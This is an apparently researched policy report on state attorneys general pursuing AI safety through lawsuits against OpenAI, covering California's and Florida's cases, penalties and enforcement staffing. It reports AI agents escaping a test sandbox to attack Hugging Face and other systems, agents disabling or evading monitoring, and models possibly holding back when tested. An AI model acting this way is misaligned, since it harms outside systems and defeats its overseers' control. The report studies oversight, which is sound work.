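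The settlement is about 19 times as large as the New Mexico awards, but only a little more than a month's revenue for Meta, which took in roughly $200 billion in 2025. OpenAI has less revenue and is preparing to list its shares, so it might settle sooner. But eight states have much less bargaining power than 42, and OpenAI may not want to pay them until it knows whether the others will sue.

The states moved faster against OpenAI than against Meta. They filed their main lawsuits against Meta 29 months after their first letter about Instagram for children, but sued OpenAI less than 14 months after their August 2025 letter. In that letter, they had admitted that government watchdogs acted too slowly on social media.

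Even so, the Meta case settled about 34 months after the states sued. At that pace, the eight states would settle with OpenAI around August 2029. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models at issue many times. The states could get safeguards sooner by asking a judge for a preliminary injunction, but they would usually have to show that they are likely to win.

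## Can these powers reach loss of control and other large-scale risks?

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 were mostly concerned with what ChatGPT tells its users. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued a month later over experimental AI agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company. His case is the best test so far of whether an attorney general can use older laws against a loss-of-control incident. He has a reasonable chance of winning where an incident has already happened, or where OpenAI made specific safety claims that were untrue. Persuading a judge to order steps to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened would be much harder. As of early December, no judge appears to have ruled on these questions.

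### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep AI agents away from outside systems. Agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

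The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. The complaint later cites about 700 agents and roughly 17,600 separate actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

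Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its usual safeguards when it experiments with models. There is a good reason to do this, because a developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack. A ban on such tests would leave OpenAI knowing less about the dangers of its own models. Bonta's complaint about containment and monitoring is stronger. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

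### Why the counts differ

According to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported that the company had published only 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October.

Neither side appears to have explained the difference, but the two numbers probably measure different things. Bonta's figure covers every loss of control during testing that OpenAI reported to him, while OpenAI's covers the cases it has investigated and chosen to write up. An agent that left its sandbox and did nothing harmful might count toward the 80 without being described in a public report. One report could also cover several related incidents, and OpenAI may have found more incidents after mid-October.

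*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes a far larger number of incidents, tens of thousands, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating. That total includes much milder behavior, such as agents prompting themselves or trying to get around a monitor. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

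The difference between 19 and 80 could matter in court. OpenAI might have deceived people if it implied that its published list of incidents was complete, but publishing only some of them was not deceptive in itself.

### The subpoena dispute

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, alleging that the company had "failed to substantially comply". He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

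Bonta filed a full lawsuit instead of only asking a judge to enforce the subpoena. That gave him the right to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can still object to particular requests, but a judge can punish it for ignoring an order to answer them. Delaware is still investigating by subpoena.

The investigation was of some use before the lawsuit, because the public would probably not know about the 80 incidents if OpenAI had not told Bonta. But the total is little help in judging how serious each incident was or whether OpenAI fixed the cause, and Bonta says he did not get those details.

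### Safety promises as deceptive claims

Bonta's first theory is deception. OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely, and Bonta alleges that this was misleading. His argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI made a specific claim about its safety practices. For example, its Preparedness Framework calls for a continuous and robust monitoring system.
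2. OpenAI did not do what it claimed. Bonta alleges that it never put such a system in place.
3. The claim was likely to mislead a reasonable member of the public about something that mattered to them.
4. A judge can therefore order OpenAI to stop making the claim and to pay a penalty.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. He also does not have to find a customer who lost money, though a private plaintiff would. He could sue before any accident, as soon as he had evidence that a company's description of its safety testing was false.

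OpenAI will probably contest the first step. A court would treat "we take safety seriously" as too vague to be false. A framework is more specific, but parts of it describe what a company plans to do, and a company that fails to carry out a plan did not necessarily lie about it. Bonta's case will be strongest where OpenAI said something was already in place and its records show it was not.

The third step could also fail, because few ChatGPT users have read the Preparedness Framework or chosen the product for OpenAI's sandboxes. A business that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems has more reason to care. OpenAI can also say that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Bonta cites those warnings as evidence that the company knew the danger, but they also make it harder to argue that OpenAI hid it.

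A California precedent helps him argue that statements like these count as marketing. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters in which it denied that its suppliers mistreated factory workers. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment protects. The California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can be commercial speech when it makes them to win customers, so the state can punish the company if they are false. Statements about how OpenAI tests its models seem similar. Nike settled, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

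The larger problem is that the remedy may not make a company safer. If a judge orders OpenAI to stop making a false claim about its monitoring, the company can either improve the monitoring or delete the claim. California's SB 53 makes it hard to delete all such claims, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but a company can still write a framework that promises very little.

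SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can, however, be based on violations of other laws. SB 53 also doesn't apply well to the attack itself. As passed in 2025, it required a developer to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, although it separately covered some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

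### Unsafe testing as a public nuisance

Bonta's second theory is that testing powerful models without adequate containment endangers everyone who uses an internet-connected computer, and that a court can order OpenAI to end the danger. This theory does not depend on anything OpenAI told the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office objected to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

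This theory could cover more of what happens inside a laboratory than deception does, but Bonta would have to prove more. It would apply to a model that OpenAI never releases and to a company that has made no promises.

Bonta first has to show that the danger affects the public. California's definition of a nuisance includes obstructing the free use of property, and a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI can argue that breaking into Hugging Face wronged only Hugging Face, which can sue for itself. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. If he can prove several such attacks, OpenAI will have more difficulty describing the problem as a dispute between two companies.

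The interference also has to be substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. OpenAI has a decent argument, since testing a model's hacking abilities is partly meant to make it safe to release. Bonta can accept that the tests are useful and still argue that running them in a poorly secured sandbox was unreasonable. The judge would then have to decide how secure a sandbox should be, which is a technical question.

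Knowledge may be the easiest element for Bonta to prove. In the 2017 lead-paint case, the appeals court required proof that the companies had actually known about the hazard they helped create. OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks, and its staff had linked suspicious activity to a test in late June. The company could reply that it knew about the general danger but not that this particular sandbox would fail. Each earlier escape that Bonta can show the company knew about would weaken that reply.

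The theory could still fail at the last stage, when Bonta asks for an order. A court can end a nuisance only if it still exists, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Bonta points to OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These reports suggest that the danger continues, but they also show that OpenAI was looking for problems and publishing them. If the reports help Bonta win, other companies may become more reluctant to publish theirs.

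Courts are generally unwilling to ban conduct because of a harm that may never happen. Bonta might be able to show that another break-in is "highly probable", as the New Mexico court required, because he can point to dozens of losses of control in a short period. He is very unlikely to be able to show this for an AI system shutting down a power grid or permanently escaping human control, since neither has happened and experts disagree widely about how likely either is.

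The law's treatment of low probabilities is a serious weakness. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, which should worry any regulator, but the experiment will probably cause no harm. A judge who asks whether harm is highly probable would have to allow it.

### Counting violations

Bonta wants penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts:

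| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each day of a misleading claim, for one year | 365 | $912,500 | $1.8 million |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| Each user misled | 10 million (hypothetical) | $25 billion | $50 billion |

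A penalty of $400,000 would be negligible for a company worth $852 billion, but one of $25 billion would equal about 3% of its value, enough to worry investors before a stock-market listing.

California's Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as a single violation, so courts have chosen a unit to suit each case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's highest court counted the people who had heard false statements rather than each false statement. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a $6.8 million penalty against the online retailer Overstock. The trial judge had counted the days on which its website showed misleading price comparisons.

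Five years later, another appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 for each misleading communication. The appeals court removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said.

These cases suggest that Bonta would need evidence connecting each user to a misleading statement. Ten million Californians may well have used ChatGPT, but they did not necessarily all see a claim about sandboxes. His argument would be stronger if OpenAI had put a similar claim where all users see it, such as on a sign-up page. He could also argue that OpenAI should have told every user about the risk, which is closer to how the New Mexico court counted users of Meta's platforms. OpenAI would reply that it had no duty to disclose a security test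 in another part of the company to people who wanted help with an essay.

The nuisance theory does not support such a large count because it does not involve misleading anyone. If Bonta proves only that the testing was unsafe, it would be more natural to count incidents or experiments than users.

A judge would decide all this without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to one when the state seeks penalties under this law. The judge must impose some penalty for each violation but can set it well below $2,500, after considering how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much money the defendant has. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would also limit the total. A $25 billion penalty is possible in theory but is not a realistic forecast.

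Bonta sued the foundation as well as the company, but any penalty the foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that he is supposed to protect. He may have named the foundation mainly because it controls the company, so an order that binds both would be harder to evade.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits would be difficult to calculate, because an experimental model earns nothing during a test, and the profit comes later from products the test may have helped to improve.

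### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida has asked for a more drastic order than California has. Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. His ten claims include deception, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Most of the case is about harm to people who use ChatGPT, but two parts are relevant to frontier safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that it tests ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety for profit. It also uses Altman's warnings about human extinction to argue that ChatGPT is defectively designed. Florida law lets a court weigh a product's dangers against its benefits, and the attorney general argues that OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it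 believed the dangers included extinction.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a warning about what future AI might do is not evidence that the version of ChatGPT on sale in June 2026 could do it. Uthmeier seems to recognize this, since he turns next to the "more immediate" dangers of self-harm and violence. The warnings may still help him show that OpenAI knew it was working with a dangerous technology.

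OpenAI first moved the lawsuit to federal court, arguing that Uthmeier had cited a federal law on children's privacy. On 10 July, Florida asked for the case to be sent back to state court, saying it had sued only under state law (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The case had evidently gone back by 28 September, when Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction.

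He wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked for an order keeping minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and for limits on how OpenAI describes ChatGPT and how closely the chatbot imitates a person. As evidence of danger, he cited the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health portal.

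Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had already endorsed the idea. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote (quoted in Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the myth, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. But Altman's public support for slowing down does not mean that he wants a court to slow OpenAI alone. A company may be willing to stop only if its competitors also have to stop.

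OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). He also said that policies should apply to the whole industry. On the day of Uthmeier's request, OpenAI canceled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns.

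The pause ended on 1 October, three days after Uthmeier filed. OpenAI may have had good reasons to resume, but without an injunction it did not have to convince a judge or anyone else outside the company. No court appears to have ruled on Florida's request by early December.

To get a court order before trial, Uthmeier would normally have to show that he is likely to win the case, that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and that the order would serve the public. He has a fairly good chance of getting one on children's data or misleading advertising, where a judge can say exactly what OpenAI must stop doing.

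The Florida attorney general's request about new models has several problems. Florida's consumer law covers "trade or commerce", defined as activities such as advertising, offering and distributing a product. Training an unreleased model in another state does not clearly fit, so he would probably have to rely on nuisance or negligence. His June complaint also could not have mentioned the Hugging Face attack, and judges are usually reluctant to grant early orders based on events outside the complaint, though Florida can amend it. A county judge would also in effect decide whether OpenAI can develop models anywhere, because the company cannot train one only for Florida.

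It is also unclear who would approve the guardrails. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants "third-party approved" protections before OpenAI continues developing what the state calls a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". The judge would have to choose an auditor and decide what the auditor should require.

The financial threat is more straightforward. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and Uthmeier says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If the court counted one willful violation for each of one million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. OpenAI would object to that count on much the same grounds as in California.

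### OpenAI's answer to California

OpenAI objects that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Pusateri told Boone that, since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

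As in the eight states' lawsuits, the first point is a poor defense against a deception claim. It is a better defense against the nuisance claim. If other developers use similar sandboxes, OpenAI could ask for the restraint that Judge Biedscheid showed over industry-wide features in the Meta case. Bonta would answer that it was OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face. A separate lawsuit by nonprofits against five developers may avoid this objection.

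Bonta also said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is probably right legally, since an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. It is harder to say what standard of care the company owed. Laws against hacking often require someone to have acted knowingly, which would be difficult to prove about a company that did not want its agents to break in anywhere. This may be one reason to use nuisance law, which can apply to a person who knowingly created a danger without wanting the harm.

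OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in a widow's lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. It could try the same defense against states that sue over the chatbot's answers. The defense would be less useful in California, where Bonta is suing over a break-in and OpenAI's factual claims about itself.

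Very little has happened in the California case since it began. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No later filing appears to be public, which is not surprising because a defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss some claims by arguing that they fail even if all the facts Bonta alleges are true. A ruling on that request would be the first real evidence of whether nuisance law covers AI testing.

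### Acting late, and without a technical standard

The most common objection to using courts for AI safety is that they act after the harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, and California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed it. By then OpenAI had paused training, resumed it and continued developing new models. Even an emergency order would have come too late, because OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face reported it.

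This objection is weaker when a small incident gives warning of a bigger one. If Bonta gets an order that makes OpenAI contain its agents properly, he will have acted after the attack on Hugging Face but before a possible attack on a hospital or a power company. Aviation regulators also learn a great deal from near misses, but they expect routine reports of them, whereas Bonta says he could not get full details even with a subpoena.

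Penalties can also discourage carelessness before anything goes wrong, but a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $852 billion caused $10 trillion in damage, it would pay less than 9% of the cost even if a court took everything it had. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the worst disasters, and it doesn't deter a company at all from risking one that would leave no working courts.

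The other objection is that judges do not know how to run an AI laboratory. An injunction has to be clear enough that the defendant knows what would violate it. An order to "test models safely" would be too vague. An order not to test models on computers connected to the internet would be clear, but it might block useful research, and it would not help if an agent found a connection that nobody knew about. A detailed technical order could be out of date before an appeals court finished reviewing it.

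Judges can get around some of this. They can appoint an independent expert to check compliance, or approve a settlement in which the two sides have worked out the technical terms themselves. They can also hold a company to its own standards. If OpenAI's framework calls for continuous monitoring, a judge could order that monitoring without having to design it. But the company wrote the standard and may be able to rewrite it, unless the order forbids it.

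The same reasoning applies to other large-scale risks. If a developer announced that its model would not help amateurs make biological weapons, while its own tests showed that the safeguards failed one time in five, an attorney general who obtained those results could sue for deception without waiting for anyone to make a weapon. A nuisance claim would be harder, because a criminal would have to misuse the model before any harm occurred, and the developer would argue that the criminal was responsible. If the developer had instead disclosed the poor results and released the model anyway, the deception claim would largely disappear, but the danger would be just as great.

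## Do the offices have the staff and technical skill?

A court order or a signed promise does little good unless somebody can check whether the company complies. Attorneys general have many lawyers who can read a contract or question a witness, but very few people who can tell whether an AI model's safeguards work. California proposed 12 new AI posts in its 2026 budget, and New York announced an AI unit that November. Most other offices would probably have to hire or borrow technical help to investigate a frontier AI company properly.

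### California's staff and budget

California publishes the most detail. The proposed 2026–27 budget gave its Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, 6,093 positions and $691 million for legal services, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) lists the posts the governor wanted to add for new technology laws and online gambling. For comparison, the department requested $4.1 million for 16 limited-term antitrust positions in 2026–27, according to MLex (2026).

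| Work | New posts | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing SB 53, the frontier AI safety law | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Enforcing AB 853, on labeling AI-made content | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Enforcing AB 56, on social media warning labels | 2 | $0.6 million |
| Suing illegal online gambling companies | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Antitrust cases | 16, all temporary | $4.1 million |

The 12 AI posts would make up about 0.2% of the department's workforce. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was about 55,000 times what California proposed to spend in a year enforcing SB 53.

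Checking a company's claims takes far fewer people than building its models, so that comparison understates the office's capacity. The gambling request is a better guide to how much work a small team can do. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) said that two lawyers and a secretary would handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle three to five cases at once. The SB 53 staff will probably manage fewer, because AI cases are more technical and the same people have to review whistleblower complaints. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a shortage of lawyers does not look like the main problem.

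The technical budget is much smaller. The department expected to spend $250,000 on outside consultants for SB 53. For the social media law, it estimated that experts would charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours. Split equally among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that is 50 to 100 hours each, or roughly one to two and a half weeks of one expert's time.

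The department also told legislators that it lacked the legal and technical resources to enforce AB 853, which mostly concerns whether companies disclose that a picture or recording came from AI. The department was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress what it lacked. Still, checking those disclosures should be easier than judging a frontier model's safety tests.

Some of the funding is also insecure. The posts for AB 853 and AB 56 depend on a fund that receives penalties from consumer-protection cases. California lent $280 million from this fund to its general budget over two years, and the Senate committee projected that the balance would fall from $216 million to $1.9 million by the end of 2026–27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28 but has no mandatory deadline. A large penalty against an AI company would help refill the fund, which gives the office a reason to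 prefer a penalty to a promise of better testing. The SB 53 posts do not have this problem because the general budget pays for them.

### Did California fill its AI posts?

In 2025 the legislature considered a much bigger program. SB 69, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required the attorney general to recruit or train lawyers and technical staff who specialize in AI. McNerney argued that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to understand the technology, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The department estimated that it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year and said it could not set up the program without new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69*.

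A month later Newsom signed SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, so no other agency can step in if the office has too few people. Bonta said in February 2026 that he was "beefing up" his in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)).

That spring his office advertised for a technical adviser with at least three years' experience, at $114,000 to $153,000 a year, and for a technology lawyer at up to $193,000. A frontier AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Some people will take the state job anyway because they care about the work, but the office may have trouble keeping them.

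The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved all the AI posts as proposed, but this was one chamber's plan, not the final budget. It is unclear how many of the posts the office has filled. The California Department of Justice's *Current DAG Vacancies* (2026), which lists its openings for lawyers on 21 August, has 19 entries, none in consumer protection or AI. The office may have hired its AI lawyers by then, or it may not have advertised all the jobs yet. The list does not cover technologists.

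### New York, Delaware and Texas

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on 17 November 2026. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 and help investigators elsewhere in the office with technical questions, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. James does not appear to have said how many staff it will have. The unit also covers privacy, cybersecurity, scams and online safety, so frontier AI may get only a small part of its time.

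The RAISE Act also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law's disclosure rules. Its budget is about $9 million, roughly four times what California proposed for enforcing SB 53. California also splits the work between agencies. Its Office of Emergency Services was to get two posts and $618,000 to set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. In both states, the lawyers who might sue a developer will need information from another agency.

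Delaware and Texas do not appear to have published how many of their staff work on AI. Delaware's attorney general also prosecutes local crimes, so much of her staff works on criminal cases. Jennings used outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis in the OpenAI review, which suggests that she didn't have enough specialists for a deal of that size. Texas set up a privacy team in 2024 and expected it to become the largest in any state. Privacy lawyers are used to demanding technical records from companies, but they may not know how to test an AI model.

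In a small state, the person responsible for AI is likely to be a consumer lawyer who also deals with car dealers and robocalls. Even California expects its consumer lawyers to be generalists. A job notice from the National Association of Attorneys General lists AI as one of several subjects they cover, along with discrimination and online safety. They also try cases, negotiate settlements and review proposed laws.

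Attorneys general also have to compete with other state agencies for technologists. In a November 2026 report by an association of state technology chiefs, 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop. The respondents were describing how their governments manage AI generally, not law enforcement, but they would want to hire many of the same people as attorneys general.

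### What oversight requires

Supervising a frontier AI company involves several kinds of work, and a good lawyer can do only some of them.

| Task | Who can do it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Check board seats, share rights and notices | Staff lawyers | Bonta and Jennings negotiated these terms with OpenAI |
| Compare safety claims with internal documents | Staff lawyers with technical advice | California has sued, but says OpenAI gave it very little |
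| Read a safety evaluation | A technical adviser, with outside experts for the hardest parts | California advertised for an adviser in 2026 |
| Audit incident logs | Outside experts | No attorney general is known to have done this for a frontier AI company |
| Judge whether a safeguard works | Outside testers with access to the model | No attorney general is known to have done this for a frontier model |
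| Value a nonprofit's stake | An investment bank | Moelis advised Delaware |

If a company reports that its model failed to break into a test network in 100 attempts, a lawyer can check whether the company ran the test it promised. But it takes a specialist to ask whether the model had enough time and the right tools, or whether it recognized the test and held back.

Judging a safeguard is harder still, because somebody has to try to defeat it. The testers need access to the model, and they have to repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model, because a safeguard that worked on one version may fail on the next.

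Auditing logs is usually slow and expensive. An expert who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 or so actions in the Hugging Face attack would need 293 hours and cost between $147,000 and $293,000 at the rates California expects to pay. The attack is one of more than 80 incidents that Bonta alleges, and auditing it alone could use up the whole year's consultant budget for SB 53.

An office could save a lot of money by having an AI model read the logs and pick out the important parts for an expert. But the model might miss something, and the best models come from the company under investigation or its competitors, so the state would at least need to check a sample of the logs by hand.

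### Lack of skill and lack of access

The problem California Attorney General Bonta describes in his lawsuit is getting details of OpenAI's incidents. Even a large technical staff could not audit logs that OpenAI had not handed over. The complaint names eight lawyers from his office besides Bonta, so he has been able to assign a fair-sized legal team to the case.

But a lack of technical skill can limit the information an office obtains. An expert can tell a lawyer which records a well-run test should produce, such as network logs from the sandbox and any alerts from the monitoring system. The lawyer can then name those records in a subpoena and notice when one is missing. A company can more easily answer a vague request with blog posts. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI failed to provide details, but this does not show that his office asked the wrong questions, because it is unclear how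 specific his subpoenas were.

If a judge orders OpenAI to hand over everything, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office could receive records of work by hundreds of AI agents and have too few people who understand the records. OpenAI could also make them harder to use by producing far more than the state needs.

### Ways to borrow expertise

Delaware's use of Moelis is a good example of when to hire an adviser, because investment banks value companies all the time and it would make little sense for Jennings to employ a team of bankers permanently. The drawback, besides the fee, is that banks also want business from companies like OpenAI, especially before a stock-market listing. There is no sign that this affected Moelis's advice. A state could reduce the risk by asking its adviser to turn down work from the company under review for a few years.

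Technical experts can have similar conflicts. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. Academic researchers may depend on a company for computing power or access to its models. If a state ruled out everyone with such a connection, it might have few good candidates left.

Making the company pay for experts would help a small office most. Under paragraph 20 of the California memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation pays for experts whom the attorney general hires to review certain corporate changes. Because the attorney general chooses them, they have less reason to please OpenAI than if the company had hired them. But the foundation could dispute an expert's bill as unreasonable, and paragraph 20 does not cover routine oversight. If Attorney General Bonta wanted an expert to study the Hugging Face logs, he would need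 another source of funding.

A state can also hire private lawyers who take a share of whatever it wins. The state pays little or nothing if it loses, so even a small office can afford to sue a rich company. Texas used private firms in its facial recognition lawsuit against Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. It is unclear how the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 pay the outside lawyers they share.

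Contingency fees can distort a safety case. A lawyer who gets 20% of the recovery earns $200 million from a $1 billion settlement, but nothing from a promise to build a better sandbox. The lawyer may want to trade the promise for more cash. The California Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), an earlier stage of the lead-paint litigation. It allowed local governments to use contingency-fee lawyers in a nuisance case, but only if government lawyers kept control of important decisions, including whether to settle. That rule helps only if the government lawyers understand the case well enough to disagree with the lawyers they hired.

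States can also share the cost of experts. If each of the 42 states investigating OpenAI contributed $50,000, they would have $2.1 million, more than eight times California's consultant budget for SB 53. But they would have to agree on whom to hire and what to ask. The lead states would learn the most, and an office that only signed the final settlement might not be able to check later whether OpenAI was following it.

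The National Association of Attorneys General trains state lawyers, which is much cheaper than hiring specialists. A short course can teach a lawyer what a safety evaluation is and which documents to request, but not how to find a vulnerability in a sandbox. Trainers who work for or advise AI companies may also present the industry's usual practices as better than they are.

Some attorneys general are learning directly from the companies. In November 2025 the Attorney General Alliance, another association of these officials, started an AI task force with developers including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Orrick (2026). Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, lead the task force, which is supposed to identify new problems and develop basic safeguards, particularly for children.

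The companies can tell the officials things that few outsiders know, such as which safeguards are practical and how much they cost. But ten states are now suing OpenAI, and the company has an interest in what attorneys general consider a reasonable safeguard. If the task force adopted a weak standard, OpenAI could cite it in court. Jackson and Brown have still been willing to confront AI companies. Nine days after the task force first met, their states helped lead the letter to xAI about sexual images.

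Independent auditors could eventually do some of the technical work. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a new system for auditing the safety of AI models. If such audits were available, an attorney general could start from an auditor's report instead of testing a model from scratch. How far the office could rely on the report would depend on who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor could see models the company uses only internally.

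### After the 2026 elections

Both officials who negotiated with OpenAI are likely to stay in office until January 2031. In Delaware, Jennings won the Democratic nomination in September (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and Democrats then won every statewide office (Baker, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*, 2026). Her new four-year term should begin on 5 January 2027, since the state's attorneys general traditionally take office on the first Tuesday of January. She could run again because the office has no term limit (Ballotpedia, *Attorney General of Delaware*).

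Bonta was the clear favorite in California and very probably won. The California Secretary of State's *Attorney General* (2026) lists more than 4.6 million votes for him in an early count of the June primary, and no Republican has won a statewide office there since 2006. California limits its attorneys general to two terms, according to Ballotpedia's *California Attorney General*, so this term would be his last.

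That means people who know why they asked for the 2025 conditions will oversee them for about four more years. Texas will have less continuity, because Ken Paxton ran for the US Senate instead of seeking another term as attorney general. A new attorney general can drop an investigation, change its aims or move its staff to other work.

Staff turnover could weaken oversight as much as an election could. Most of California's state lawyers are civil servants who keep their jobs when the attorney general changes, and the eight SB 53 posts are permanent. But a team that small can lose much of its knowledge when one person leaves. If the technical adviser has attended two years of private meetings with OpenAI, a replacement will need good notes to notice if the company contradicts what it said earlier. The adviser might also leave to work for an AI company, which would then know how the state investigates.

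The legislature can also cut permanent posts in a later budget. A new California governor takes office in January 2027 and will propose the next budget.

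## Can states fill the gap when federal enforcers step back?

Attorneys general with few AI specialists may also have to take on work that federal agencies have dropped. Cleary Gottlieb's *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps* (2026) quotes Rob Bonta as saying, "If they're not going to do it, we'll do it." States can bring many of the consumer-protection cases that federal agencies no longer pursue, and state penalties are often easier to get than federal ones. States cannot take over export controls or diplomacy. There is also little evidence that they generally do more because federal agencies do less. The federal retreat on frontier AI is smaller than Bonta's remark suggests. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned one broad legal theory about AI tools, but in 2026 it began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

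### What the FTC dropped and what it kept

The FTC was looking at frontier AI companies before most attorneys general were. In July 2023 it told OpenAI to hand over its advertising claims about ChatGPT's accuracy and its research on what users understood, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases together as Operation AI Comply (Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*).

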